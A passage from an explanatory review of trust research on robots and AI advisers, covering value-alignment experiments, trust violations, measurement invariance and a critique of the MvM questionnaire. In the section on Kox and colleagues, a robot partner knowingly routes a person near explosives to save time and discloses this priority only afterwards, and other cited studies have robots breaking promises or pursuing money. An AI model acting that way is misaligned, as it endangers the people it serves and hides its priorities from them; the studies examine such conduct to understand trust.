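For example, suppose the adviser assumes that the participant's weight is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal probability. At the site with a 70% chance of a gunman, it uses the average of 0.5 and recommends going in without the armoured robot. The participant's trust is 0.5. If she sends the armoured robot anyway, the probability that her weight is 0.7 rises from 50% to 99% under the simulation's settings, because someone with a weight of 0.3 would hardly ever do that. If she follows the advice, the probability falls only to 36%. Agreement is much less informative than refusal because a participant with a weight of 0.7 might still follow the advice if she trusted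 the adviser.

The adviser also keeps a running estimate of her trust, raising it after each success and lowering it after each failure. A recommendation counts as a success if it turned out at least as well as the alternative, judged by her weights.

The team compared three strategies:

- The non-learner keeps its own weights and assumes that the participant shares them.
- The non-adaptive learner estimates her weights and uses them to predict her trust and her choices, but its recommendations still follow its own weights.
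- The adaptive learner estimates her weights and adopts them as its own.

The non-adaptive learner is a useful control. If people trusted the adaptive learner more only because it could predict them better, they should trust the non-adaptive learner more too.

### Trust in the three strategies

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) reports two experiments with students at the University of Michigan. Each student completed three missions, one with each strategy, in an order that varied between students. After every site, they rated their trust in the adviser's recommendations on a slider. After every mission, they answered a nine-question trust scale and six questions about whether they intended to rely on the adviser.

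The two experiments gave the adviser different priors over users' health weights. In one, with 24 students, every weight was equally likely, as if the designers knew nothing about the users. The two strategies that never adapted took their fixed weights from this uniform prior, whose average is 0.5. In the other, with 30 students, the researchers estimated the prior from earlier players' choices, and it was weighted towards saving health, which most people prefer.

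| Average result | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Uniform prior (24 students)** | | | |
| Trust during the mission (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust at the end (0–1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Trust scale (0–100) | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
| Recommendations followed (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely (1–7) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| **Prior from earlier players (30 students)** | | | |
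| Trust during the mission (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Trust at the end (0–1) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Trust scale (0–100) | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| Recommendations followed (of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely (1–7) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

With the uniform prior, students trusted the adaptive learner far more than the other two, and these differences were statistically significant. They also reported less frustration with it. The non-adaptive learner did hardly better than the non-learner, so estimating a person's weights had almost no benefit unless the adviser acted on them.

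Students trusted the three strategies nearly equally under the better prior. The only significant difference was that they intended to rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adjustments made the adaptive learner seem unpredictable, but they did not test this explanation.

Together, the two experiments suggest that trust depends more on how well the robot's priorities match the user's than on whether the robot adapts. Trust in the non-learner averaged 0.42 when its fixed weights came from the uniform prior and 0.73 when they came from earlier players, a larger gap than the one between the non-learner and the adaptive learner in the first experiment. This comparison is across different groups of students, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each experiment. If it holds, though, a manager may not need a forklift that learns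 each worker's weights. She could ask a sample of workers to choose between plans and set one weight for everybody, as long as the workers mostly agree, as these students apparently did.

These publications contain fewer replications than their number suggests. In 2023, Bhat and colleagues reported on 12 engineering students with the uniform prior while still collecting data, so the 12 are probably among the 24. A later book chapter by Bhat repeats the figures for the 24.

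### Different priorities or bad advice?

The adaptive learner's advantage could have come from its priorities or from how well it seemed to perform. The team counted a recommendation as a success only if the result was good by the participant's own weights, so an adviser with different weights performs worse by definition. This measure of performance therefore cannot separate the two explanations.

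The students also could not easily tell whether the adviser had different priorities or was performing badly. According to Bhat, they knew that the mission had two goals but not which strategy the adviser was using. With a health weight of 0.5 and the simulation's costs, the adviser would recommend going in without the armoured robot even when the drone reported a 90% chance of a gunman. A student who followed that advice and lost health might have concluded that the adviser valued time too highly, was ignoring the drone, or was broken. The questionnaires had students rate their overall trust, but not ability and value congruence separately, so we cannot tell from the results which conclusion they drew.

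The researchers measured how well each mission went by combining the remaining health and time, using weights that students had stated beforehand. With the uniform prior, the scores were 45.9 for the non-learner, 49.1 for the non-adaptive learner and 51.6 for the adaptive learner. The differences were not significant, but students felt that they had performed better with the adaptive learner. These scores are for the whole human-robot team, and students usually had enough information to overrule bad advice, so a team could do well even with a poor adviser. The rise in trust could therefore still reflect better advice.

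The number of recommendations followed is also hard to interpret as reliance. Bhat reports that students made very similar choices whichever strategy the adviser used. A student who never looked at the advice would still have "followed" more of it when the adviser shared her weights. The rise from 28 to 36 may mostly reflect the adviser recommending what students would have chosen anyway, rather than students deferring to it.

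### Why risk matters in the simulation

In the simulation, Bhat paired artificial people and advisers with many combinations of health weights. When each site had a 70% chance of containing a gunman, cautious people with risk-taking advisers had very little trust in them by the end of the mission. When the chance was 30%, a mismatch made much less difference. Bhat concludes that matching a person's values is necessary for trust only when the risk is high.

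Much of this result follows from how the model was built. The simulated people judged each recommendation by what happened. If a site was empty, going straight in was the better choice whatever a person's weights were, because using the armoured robot would only have wasted time. If there was a gunman, the better choice depended on the weights. In a town with few gunmen, people therefore have few chances to find out that the adviser's weights differ from theirs.

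The same assumption generally produced low trust when the person and the adviser were both extremely averse to risk, even though their weights matched. The adviser had good reason to recommend the armoured robot before each search, but the advice looked overcautious whenever the site turned out to be empty. Bhat therefore suggests looking for a middle ground between matching a person's values completely and ignoring them.

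Real people might judge advice by what the adviser could have known at the time, and so trust a cautious adviser more than the model predicts. The experiment with 24 students does not settle this because every mission had gunmen at 23 of the 40 sites. It confirms that matching weights helps when risk is fairly high, but it had no low-risk mission for comparison. For the forklift, the simulation suggests that a mismatch in how risk is weighted could go unnoticed for months in a quiet aisle and appear only when the warehouse gets busy.

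### One explosion, two explanations

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), kept the harmful event the same and changed only the reason for it. In a computer game, 44 students, most of them Dutch, each went on two military scouting missions while a partner walked ahead to detect explosives. Half of the students had a human soldier as their partner, and the other half had a four-legged robot that an experimenter secretly controlled.

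The partner first led the student safely past an explosive. Later, another went off a few metres in front of them without hurting anyone. In one mission, the partner then admitted that it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was too weak. In the other, it explained that it had advised the quickest route because they were losing time. Both explanations acknowledged that the student had been in danger.

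Students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 before the explosion, just after it and again after the explanation. The table gives the averages for the human and robot partners combined.

| Belief and explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, error | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability, choice | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
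| Benevolence, error | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence, choice | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity, error | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity, choice | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion lowered the students' ratings of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, and ability fell most. Learning that the cause was an error raised all three ratings and returned benevolence and integrity almost to their starting levels. Learning that the cause was a choice raised ability, left integrity about the same and lowered benevolence further. Since ability and benevolence moved in opposite directions, the students cannot have been rating the partner on general liking alone.

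This supports the idea that performance and priorities are separable causes of lost trust, but the ratings only partly separate them. After the explanations, the partner that had knowingly taken a risk scored lower than the one whose sensor had failed, by 1.1 points on benevolence, 0.6 on integrity and 0.2 on ability. A low ability score was therefore not enough to identify a performance deficit without checking whether the benevolence and integrity scores were also low.

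The largest difference was also on benevolence, which MvM leaves out. Ratings of value congruence might have reflected the same complaint, because Kox and colleagues define benevolence partly as having priorities in line with the trustor's. But their benevolence items included whether the partner would act in the student's best interest. A soldier who puts the mission first might agree with the choice of route, and so rate value congruence highly, while still believing the partner had not looked after him. Kox and colleagues expect soldiers to mind the choice less than students did.

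The wording of the explanations may have increased the difference between them. Only the partner that made an error admitted failing, which is close to an apology, and students may have responded to that admission. Some students also blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the sensor was part of a robot partner. When the partner had made a choice, students learned only halfway through the mission that their safety was not its first priority. Kox and colleagues suggest that this late disclosure may have seemed dishonest, which could explain why integrity did not recover. They recommend testing a partner that states its priorities before the mission.

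Neither the ratings nor how they changed differed significantly between human and robot partners. This is weak evidence that people treat the two alike, because each group had only 22 students and both partners were characters on a screen. Students had also been told to stay close to their partner, so the experiment could not show whether they would have relied on their partner less. When asked if they would take the same partner on another mission, they gave average ratings of 2.5 after a choice and about 3 after an error, but the difference was not significant.

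Kox and colleagues designed this choice to be more realistic than those in earlier experiments, in which robots broke promises or pursued money, as the runners in Checkmate did. Designers of real robots have to decide how much danger to accept to save time, so this study is closer to the warehouse manager's problem than experiments on selfish robots. But it did not vary the partner's skill and priorities independently. Every student met one partner with a weak sensor and one that accepted danger to save time, but none met a partner with both problems or with neither.

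### Shared values in other machines

In *The effects of shared policy of medical treatment on trust*, Yokoi and Nakayachi (2018) examined whether people trust medical AI that seems to share their values. They noted that engineering research had linked trust in AI to perceived ability and integrity, but that few researchers had studied value similarity, although it was known to affect trust in people who manage risks.

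*Trust in Autonomous Cars* (Yokoi and Nakayachi, 2021) examines how trust in a self-driving car is affected by whether the car shares a person's moral beliefs about whom it should protect. People considered a moral dilemma, then read about a car that made either the same decision as they had or the opposite one. Some people hold the utilitarian belief that the car should do the most good overall, for example by saving the larger number of people, while others hold the deontological belief that it should never deliberately harm anyone. In two of the three experiments, Yokoi and Nakayachi found no statistical evidence that sharing a deontological belief affected trust. They conclude that the effect of shared moral beliefs depends on which belief the car shares.

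One possible reason is that people can see some priorities in a machine's behaviour more easily than others. In these dilemmas, a car that refuses to harm a bystander usually has to stay on course, which is also what a car would do if it had failed to detect the danger. A car that swerves to save more people has obviously reacted to something. If this explanation is right, shared priorities may do little to increase trust when the behaviour they produce looks like a malfunction.

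Mehrotra and colleagues studied AI agents in a hostage rescue and found that trust correlated with perceived value similarity. They tried to keep the agents' performance constant. All five agents reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, and only the rest of their advice expressed different values. More than 72% of participants chose to enter the building with the agent they had ranked highest on value similarity and trust. Of the 55 who explained their choice, 42% mentioned shared values, and one wrote that the agent "thinks the same way as me". Another 23% preferred an agent because its advice was balanced.

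But agents given the same facts may not have seemed equally competent. One agent, designed to promote security and self-direction, told participants to follow official protocols, then told them that how to deal with the situation was up to them. Someone about to confront a kidnapper could find the second statement useless, even if she values self-direction. Mehrotra and colleagues did not measure perceived competence, so they could not check whether it explained some of the correlation.

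*Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) compared trust in a human expert and an AI, and found that participants relied more on the one they trusted less morally. The 428 participants operated a drone in a simulation, with help from the human expert in one mission and the AI in the other. Some had to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory, and the rest had to shoot down a terrorist's drone where it would kill the fewest people. They had 30 seconds for each decision.

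The options forced a choice between the most probable success and the highest expected benefit. In one example, the drone could go to a place with an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87 or a 48% chance of saving 92. The first option had the best chance of saving anyone, but it would save about 28 people on average, compared with about 44 for each of the others. The human and the AI each recommended the most probable success in two decisions and the highest expected benefit in two others, so their advice was of the same quality and reflected the same mix of priorities.

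Participants still rated the AI as more capable and the human as somewhat more morally trustworthy on the MDMT. The advice gave them no reason to distinguish between the two, so they must have based these ratings at least partly on what they already believed about people and machines. A robot may therefore get a lower value congruence score than a person who makes the same trade-offs, because raters assume that a machine has worse values. However, participants rated both experts side by side, which may have encouraged them to look for a contrast.

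Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants accepted the AI's advice and decisions more often than the human's, even though the AI had a lower moral rating. For these decisions, believing that an adviser was capable seems to have mattered more for reliance than believing that it was moral. Priorities may still have mattered, but comparing the two experts could not reveal the effect of a match. Each expert switched between two kinds of advice, so neither would have matched a participant who consistently preferred one kind.

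In a dissertation on moral advice, Wolff found that human and AI advisers were about equally persuasive across four studies. The advice's influence depended on how well it aligned with people's norms, how useful they found it, and features of the dilemma. This fits the idea that priorities and performance both matter for trust, but being persuaded by advice is not the same as trusting the adviser.

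### What people can tell from a robot's behaviour

These experiments make it likely that shared priorities affect trust, but they provide less evidence that this effect is separate from that of perceived performance. Bhat and Shi changed the adviser's weights directly and found a large effect, but people could have seen the mismatched adviser as incompetent. Mehrotra and colleagues gave every agent the same facts but relied on a correlation. Twyman and colleagues still separate the two effects most clearly, because they varied accuracy and shared values independently, but their advisers were not robots and the shared values had nothing to do with the task.

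Some experiments may also have found clearer effects than others because they differed in how people learned the machine's priorities. The students in Michigan had to work out the adviser's weights from its recommendations. Kox and colleagues' partner stated its priority in a sentence, and students' ratings of its benevolence then fell while their ratings of its ability rose. Before the explanation, students knew only that something had exploded, and their ratings after the two missions were almost identical.

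A robotic forklift normally doesn't explain its actions. When it passes too close to a worker's feet, she sees the near miss but not the trade-off between risk and time that caused it, and she may well lower her rating of its ability. A manager could post the forklift's priorities on the wall, for example that it accepts a certain risk to save a certain number of seconds, and see whether workers then complain about its priorities instead of its driving.

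A stronger test would use four versions of the forklift, combining good or poor sensors with weights that do or don't match the worker's. The experimenters would tell only some workers the weights. If workers can recognise priorities from behaviour alone, changing the weights should mainly affect ratings of value congruence, even among workers who weren't told the weights. If workers notice only the outcomes, poor sensors and mismatched weights should lower the same ratings.

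## When a robot's score can be compared with a person's

An experiment with four versions of the forklift would compare ratings of different robots. The warehouse manager also wants to compare the robot with its human colleague. According to *Mortal vs. Machine*, MvM lets her do so "on identical terms". But identical wording doesn't guarantee that equal beliefs about the two drivers produce equal scores. Researchers have to test for this property, which is called measurement invariance.

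### From a belief to a score

Nobody can observe a worker's belief directly, so researchers model each answer as depending partly on the belief and partly on the item. For one item, the usual model is:

score = intercept + loading × belief + error

Suppose a belief of 0 is a neutral opinion and a positive number is a favourable one. The intercept is the average score from workers with a neutral opinion. The loading is how many points the score rises when the belief rises by one unit. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word.

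Suppose a worker rates a human driver and a robot on the MvM item about whether a driver has sufficient knowledge of the work. For a human driver, the item has an intercept of 4 and a loading of 1. Her belief about his ability is 2, so, leaving out the error, she gives him 4 + 1 × 2 = 6. She thinks just as highly of the robot's ability, but she could still score it lower for either of two reasons. If "knowledge" captures only part of what she admires in a robot, the loading might be 0.5, and her answer would be 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. If workers take a point off every robot because "knowledge" seems the wrong word for software, the intercept would be 3, and her answer would be 3 + 1 × 2 = 5.

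Measurement invariance has three levels, and each adds a condition to the one before.

| Level | What must be the same for humans and robots | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which belief | Whether people's opinions have the same structure, but not the scores themselves |
| Metric | The structure and the loadings | How strongly a belief is linked to something else, such as reliance, and how much scores change |
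| Scalar | The structure, the loadings and the intercepts | Average scores |

*Mortal vs. Machine* suggests uses for its scale that require different levels of measurement invariance. In one example, nurses rate a robot that moves drip stands and the human aides who do the same job, and the hospital uses the gap between the two scores to decide what to work on. Comparing the scores this way requires scalar invariance. Metric invariance is enough to test whether ability is as closely linked to reliance for robots as for people. Tracking one robot's score over several software updates requires no invariance between humans and robots, but the items must measure trust in the same way over time.

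Some experiments on human and robot partners are therefore safer to interpret than others. In Guo's experiment in Delft, competence ratings fell by almost the same amount for the human and the robot teammate after a mistake. If people had rated every robot a fixed number of points lower, the robot's ratings would have been equally reduced before and after the mistake, and the size of the fall would not have changed. But this could explain part of why the robot's benevolence rating was much lower than the human's before the mistake.

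In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), people used the MDMT to rate a human or robot adviser that recommended either action or inaction. The human scored 4.55 for moral trust and the robot 3.66. On the MDMT's usual scale from 0 to 7, the robot's score is close to the midpoint of 3.5. This could be because many people chose the middle when they didn't know how to rate a robot's sincerity, but it could equally be because people doubted the robot's morals.

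Robot and human advisers did not differ overall in capacity trust, but robots that recommended action scored 1.29 points higher than robots that recommended inaction, compared with a difference of 0.47 points for humans. A fixed penalty for robots can't explain that result, because it would lower both robot scores equally.

### A gap with no difference in belief

Suppose a worker thinks equally well of the human and robot forklift drivers and rates them on five items about their priorities. She gives the human 6 on every item. She gives the robot 6 on four items, but the fifth asks whether it is fair in its dealings with others, and she can't think of any dealings a forklift has. She picks 4, the midpoint, as people tended to do with seemingly inapplicable items in the experiments by Chita-Tegmark and colleagues. The human's average is 6.0 and the robot's is 5.6. The manager sees a small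 priority clash where none exists, and surveying more workers who answer this way would only make the manager more confident that it does.

Adding 0.4 to every robot's score wouldn't correct the problem. If the worker thought badly of both drivers, she might give the human 2 on all five items and the robot 2 on four, again with a 4 for fairness. The human would then average 2.0 and the robot 2.4, so the fairness item would make the robot look better. In the model, this item has a loading of 0 for the robot, because the worker answers 4 whatever she thinks of the robot. If her opinion of both drivers improved from bad to good, the human's average would rise by 4 points and the robot's by only 3.2.

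A "does not apply" option can still skew the comparison. If the worker skips the fairness item for the robot, its average is 6.0, which matches the human's. But if she finds the human driver unfair and gives him 3 on that item, his average falls to 5.4, while the robot keeps its 6.0 because nobody rated its fairness. A simple solution is to leave the item out of both averages. Researchers can also keep it in a statistical model that lets its loading and intercept differ between humans and robots, and base the comparison on the remaining items, an approach called partial invariance.

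Whether an item applies can also depend on the task. In the money game Checkmate, Alarcon and colleagues asked whether the runner "tries hard to be fair in dealings with others". The question made sense for both the human and the robot, because each seemed to decide how much money to send back. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) used items from the same questionnaire for a robot that scouted dangerous buildings, but left out those on justice and fairness as irrelevant. So even if the fairness item works for a robot that shares money, it may not work for a robotic forklift.

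### Testing for invariance

To test for invariance, researchers fit the measurement model to the ratings of the robot and the person together. They first let the loadings and intercepts differ between the two, and check that the same structure fits both sets of ratings. Then they force the loadings to be equal and see how much worse the model fits, and finally do the same with the intercepts. If the same workers rate both the robot and the person, the model also has to allow for a worker's two answers to the same item being related.

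By a common rule, each step passes if the comparative fit index (1 is a perfect fit) falls by no more than 0.010 and the RMSEA (0 is a perfect fit) rises by no more than 0.015. *Measuring Positive and Negative Attitudes Associated With the Use of Artificial Intelligence* applied these limits to a questionnaire about AI in nursing, comparing people who were aware of AI in healthcare with people who were not. The questionnaire passed, because the comparative fit index started at 0.938, changed by 0.003 when the researchers made the loadings equal, and did not change further when they made the intercepts equal.

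A questionnaire can pass an overall test of whether it works the same way in two groups even when some of its items work differently. *Psychometric validation of the Turkish Brief General AI Self-Efficacy Scale* compared 700 people who knew little about AI with 176 who knew more. Requiring the loadings to be equal in both groups lowered the comparative fit index from 0.977 to 0.968, just within the limit. Yet the loadings were notably lower in the less knowledgeable group, and some were negative, meaning that people with more self-efficacy tended to score lower on those items. Researchers who test MvM should therefore report the loadings for humans and robots separately, as well as the overall fit.

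Published invariance tests between human trustees and robot or AI trustees are very rare, if there are any at all. Tests of trust questionnaires have mostly compared different groups of raters or different tasks:

- Harris, Alarcon and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Equivalence of the System Trustworthiness Scale Across Tasks*, found evidence of invariance between two tasks. They describe it as an important prerequisite for comparing averages, and report that nobody had tested this scale for it before.
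- *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) compared men with women and people of different nationalities on a scale of trust in AI. Between men and women, the comparative fit index changed by less than 0.005. Between nationalities, the structure and loadings were the same, but the researchers had to let some intercepts differ.
- *Construction and validation of the Emotional Trust in Artificial Intelligence Scale (CEIA)* found equal loadings for men and women, but only some of the intercepts were equal.

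In two of these studies, some intercepts differed even though everyone was rating AI. A colleague and a forklift differ far more as trustees than men and women do as raters, so at least some intercepts probably differ between them too. The manager wants to compare averages, so the intercepts matter most to her.

Ability items are the most likely to pass. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* notes that both people and automation have ability, but that people may not see some machines as having integrity or benevolence. Leaving out benevolence and most moral language should help MvM pass, but nobody has shown that this is enough.

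### Using one questionnaire for both

Many researchers have asked people the same questions about a human and a machine without testing for invariance. Birmingham, Hu and colleagues did this in a support group for stressed university students (*Can I Trust You?*, 2020). Three students at a time sat around a table with a Nao robot and talked about their studies for about 20 minutes. The robot asked questions such as "What do you like about school?" and sometimes confessed to worries. An operator behind a one-way mirror controlled where the robot looked and when it spoke.

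Before and after the session, each student answered the same 30 questions about the robot and about each of the two other students. Birmingham and colleagues analysed the answers of 71 of the 81 participants, excluding those who had not completed the survey or had answered the reversed items inconsistently. On a scale from −3 to 3, average trust in the other students rose by about 0.65 points and average trust in the robot by about 0.50, which was not a significant difference.

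For both the robot and the students, one factor, a general sense of trust, explained most of the variation in answers, and Cronbach's alpha was above 0.9. This similar structure is informal evidence for configural invariance. It doesn't show that the loadings or intercepts were equal, because items can correlate strongly for both trustees and still produce lower scores for one of them.

There is some reason to doubt that the loadings were equal. The eigenvalue of the main factor, which measures how much of the variation it explains, rose from 17.03 to 22.87 for the robot and fell from 24.60 to 17.48 for the students. Birmingham and colleagues take this to mean that trust in the robot became more uniform, while trust in the other students became more differentiated. If so, the items may have worked differently for each trustee by the end of the session, and the two increases in trust would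 be hard to compare. But an eigenvalue also tends to rise when people differ more in how much they trust, and they did come to differ more in how much they trusted the robot, so the change could have this simpler cause.

One item did not suit the robot. Answers to "I would trust the robot to take me to the airport" were barely related to answers to the other questions, presumably because a robot less than 60 centimetres tall can't drive. The same question makes sense for a fellow student. Birmingham and colleagues removed the two items that fitted worst, but that doesn't guarantee that the remaining items have equal intercepts.

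Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, used a larger sample of 494 people, who worked in pairs over text chat to plan a fitness app. In some pairs, the person playing the software developer pretended to be an AI. Designers rated their cognitive trust in the supposed AI at an average of 3.95 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for a human developer. Affective trust did not differ significantly (3.40 and 3.51). Their study with a written scenario had found a gap in affective trust but not in cognitive trust.

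They checked the questionnaire's structure only on the combined ratings of humans and supposed AIs. The comparative fit index was 0.911, below the 0.95 they give as acceptable. Even a perfect fit in the combined data would not have shown that the loadings and intercepts were the same for both kinds of teammate. With more than 100 ratings of each kind, the data would allow at least a first test of that.

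Ratings of a human teammate may also change when an AI appears to be on the team. Developers who were pretending to be an AI rated their partner's trustworthiness at 3.90, while developers in ordinary pairs rated theirs at 4.10. Both groups were rating a human, so the difference cannot come from items that don't suit machines. The designers may have been colder to a teammate they thought was an AI, or the developers may have enjoyed the work less while playing one. A robot's arrival in a warehouse could likewise change how workers rate each other, which would make the human driver's score a less stable benchmark than it seems.

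### What an invariance test can miss

An invariance test checks whether some items work differently from the rest. If something lowers a robot's scores on every item by about the same amount, the questionnaire will still pass, and the drop will appear in the model as a less favourable belief about the robot. At least two influences could have this effect.

People may judge a robot by comparing it with other robots, and a colleague by comparing him with other colleagues. Suppose a robot and a human forklift driver each move 30 pallets an hour, and a worker knows it. If most robots she has seen move 20 and most people move 40, she may rate the robot 6 on every ability item and the human 3. Because she is using a different standard for each, the scores are little help in working out which one she would expect to finish a job sooner.

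*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) raises a related objection to rating two systems on a single scale to decide which is more trustworthy, arguing that not all systems are graded on the same scale. People tend to judge machines on performance, but usually judge each other on moral qualities too. This is an argument about what trustworthiness is, and doesn't show how often workers change their standard when filling in a questionnaire.

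The manager could reduce the problem by stating the standard in the instructions, for example by asking workers to compare each driver with the average driver in the warehouse, human or robot. To measure perceived ability, she could also ask for numbers, such as how many pallets out of 1,000 they expect each driver to drop.

People's ratings also depend on how well things turned out for them. Gurney and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which people searched dangerous buildings in a simulation. A robot entered each building first and advised them whether to put on protective gear. Its advice followed a fixed script, so people with the same version of the robot got different results only because they chose differently when to follow the advice and when to ignore it. Afterwards, they rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on seven-point scales.

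The researchers tested whether people's share of correct decisions predicted their ratings, after accounting for the version of the robot and how often they had followed its advice. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for each additional correct decision.

| Belief about the robot | First experiment (24 decisions) | Second experiment (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | No significant link | 0.07 points |
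| Benevolence | 0.13 points | 0.10 points |
| Integrity | 0.08 points | No significant link |

In the first experiment, someone who made five more correct decisions would therefore rate the robot's benevolence about 0.6 points higher, even though the robot treated everyone who used that version the same way. The evidence on ability is weaker. Only 78 of the 199 people in the first experiment had complete ability ratings. In the second experiment, with 159 people, adding people's decisions to the analysis did not significantly improve its overall prediction of ability ratings.

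Gurney and colleagues suspect that people who did well felt good, and that their mood influenced their view of the robot. But the study did not assign results at random, so people who understood the robot's weaknesses may have both made better decisions and thought more highly of it. The researchers suggest an experiment that gives everyone similar results and varies only their mood.

MvM leaves out benevolence, the belief most consistently linked to results. This omission may protect MvM somewhat, but the integrity ratings came from only three items, so their mixed findings are a poor guide to how value congruence would behave.

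These experiments had no human partner, so they can't show whether good results improve ratings of people by as much. Even if they do, the comparison is fair only when the people rating the robot and the people rating the human have had similar luck. Alarcon and colleagues ensured this in Checkmate by having a dishonest human and a dishonest robot cost the participant the same share of the loan. Warehouse shifts aren't matched in this way. If the robot works quiet night shifts and the human works the afternoon rush, the robot's partners will meet their targets more often, and may rate it higher for that reason alone. The manager could hand out the questionnaire before workers learn whether they have earned a bonus, or have them rate each driver after shifts with similar workloads.

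## The ten-item scale and what it can diagnose

Andrew Prahl, of the communication school at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, published the MvM questionnaire in August 2025 in an appendix to *Mortal vs. Machine*. Five of its ten items are about ability and five about value congruence, and people answer each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Prahl gives no scoring rule, but the obvious one is to average each set of five. He also gives no cut-off for a low score, so once workers have rated both forklift drivers after similar shifts, the manager would have to compare the robot's scores with the human driver's, or with the robot's own from an earlier month.

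### Two scores and two remedies

A low ability score is supposed to indicate that the driver performs poorly. The manager could respond by repairing a robot or giving it better sensors, or by training a human driver. A low value congruence score is supposed to indicate a clash of priorities, which calls for changing what the driver puts first. An engineer can change a robot's priorities in its software, but Sitkin and Roth argued that formal rules may do little to change a person's values.

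*Mortal vs. Machine* gives the example of warehouse workers who rate a new robot above a veteran colleague on ability but lower on value congruence. Prahl suggests either showing workers the safety margins in the robot's planning software or making the software account for physical strain on people. Showing the margins helps if they are already wide and workers don't know it, whereas accounting for strain changes what the robot does. The low score could come from workers not knowing about the margins or from the robot's actual behavior, so the manager would still have to ask workers what bothers them.

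The diagnosis also depends on the difference between two scores, which is harder to measure than either score alone. In Mayer and Davis's surveys, Cronbach's alpha for ability and integrity was between 0.82 and 0.88, and the two scores correlated at 0.66 and 0.74. The standard formula for the reliability of a difference then gives only 0.51 to 0.54, so about half of the variation in this difference between employees would be measurement error. Averaging over many workers reduces this problem, but the manager shouldn't read much into one worker's profile.

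Prahl also offers optional items for particular fields. In the healthcare item, respondents judge whether the person or robot "prioritizes patient safety over procedural speed", and the education item is about student privacy. A warehouse item could cover whether the driver puts people's safety ahead of speed. It would name a specific priority, which none of the core items does, and so give the manager a better idea of what to change.

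But these items measure what the worker thinks the driver's priorities are, not whether the worker shares them. A worker who finds the robot much too cautious would give it a 7 for putting safety first, and including that answer in the value congruence average would raise the score. The manager could instead ask separately what the driver puts first and what it should put first, then compare the answers.

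### Where the items come from

Prahl adapted eight items from Mayer and Davis's questionnaire about top management but didn't say which original each one came from. The table matches them to the originals by wording.

| MvM item | Closest item in Mayer and Davis | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| AB1: "is very capable of performing their job" | "is very capable of performing its job" | Competence |
| AB2: "I feel confident about" the driver's abilities | "I feel very confident about top management's skills" | Competence |
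| AB3: "has sufficient knowledge about the work" | "has much knowledge about the work that needs done" | Knowledge |
| AB4: "is known to be successful" in what it is supposed to do | "is known to be successful at the things it tries to do" | Track record |
| AB5: "is reliable" | None (Prahl added it) | Reliability |
| VC1: "applies consistent rules" | "actions and behaviors are not very consistent" (reverse-scored) | Consistency |
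| VC2: never having to worry whether the driver "will follow agreed procedures" | Never having to wonder whether management "will stick to its word" | Compliance |
| VC3: "is fair" in dealings with others | "tries hard to be fair in dealings with others" | Fairness |
| VC4: decisions "reflect priorities similar to mine" | "I like top management's values" | Priorities |
| VC5: "decision trade-offs match my priorities" | None (Prahl credits the TPS-HRI) | Trade-offs |

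The ability items stay close to the originals. Replacing what managers try to do with what a driver is supposed to do is sensible, because a forklift has no intentions. The value congruence items changed more. VC2 changed from keeping promises to following procedures, and VC4 changed from whether employees liked management's values to whether the driver's priorities are similar to their own.

VC5 is attributed to the TPS-HRI, but none of the 40 items listed for that scale in the HRI Scale Database is about priorities or trade-offs. Prahl describes the scale as having 40 to 54 items and gives "kind" as an example, which is not among the 40. VC5 may therefore come from a different version of the scale, and if it doesn't, it is a new item.

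AB5 has no stated source and VC5 has a doubtful one, which weakens Prahl's statement that each item "inherits psychometric provenance from prior scales", meaning that earlier tests of those scales lend it some support. Even the adapted items have less of this support than the statement suggests, because Mayer and Davis tested theirs on managers, in longer sets and with five answer options. VC4 and VC5, the two items most directly about priorities, are among those with the least earlier testing.

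MvM also has no reverse-scored items, because Prahl turned the one about inconsistency into a positive statement. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, and they would rate any driver highly on both ability and value congruence. A few negative statements would help researchers spot this, but they also cause problems, as the arguments over Jian and colleagues' distrust items showed.

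### Two robots with the same score

Only VC4 and VC5 are about whether the driver's priorities match the worker's. VC1 and VC2 are about whether the driver follows rules and procedures, which it could do even if the worker disagrees with them. Prahl included these items on purpose, since the paper's guide to the scale lists "compliance" among the signs of value congruence. If the worker helped to write the procedures, following them may well show respect for her priorities. But if the procedure is to take plan A whenever it saves 20 seconds, a forklift that follows it perfectly will keep doing so over her objections.

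VC3 asks about fairness, although Prahl lists fairness among the things that MvM does not consider.

Suppose workers rate two robotic forklifts. The first applies its rules consistently but has the wrong priorities. The second has the right priorities but behaves erratically.

| Item | Consistent robot, wrong priorities | Erratic robot, right priorities |
|---|---|---|
| VC1: consistent rules | 6 | 2 |
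| VC2: agreed procedures | 6 | 2 |
| VC3: fairness | 5 | 5 |
| VC4: similar priorities | 2 | 6 |
| VC5: matching trade-offs | 2 | 6 |
| **Average of all five** | **4.2** | **4.2** |
| **Average of VC4 and VC5** | **2** | **6** |

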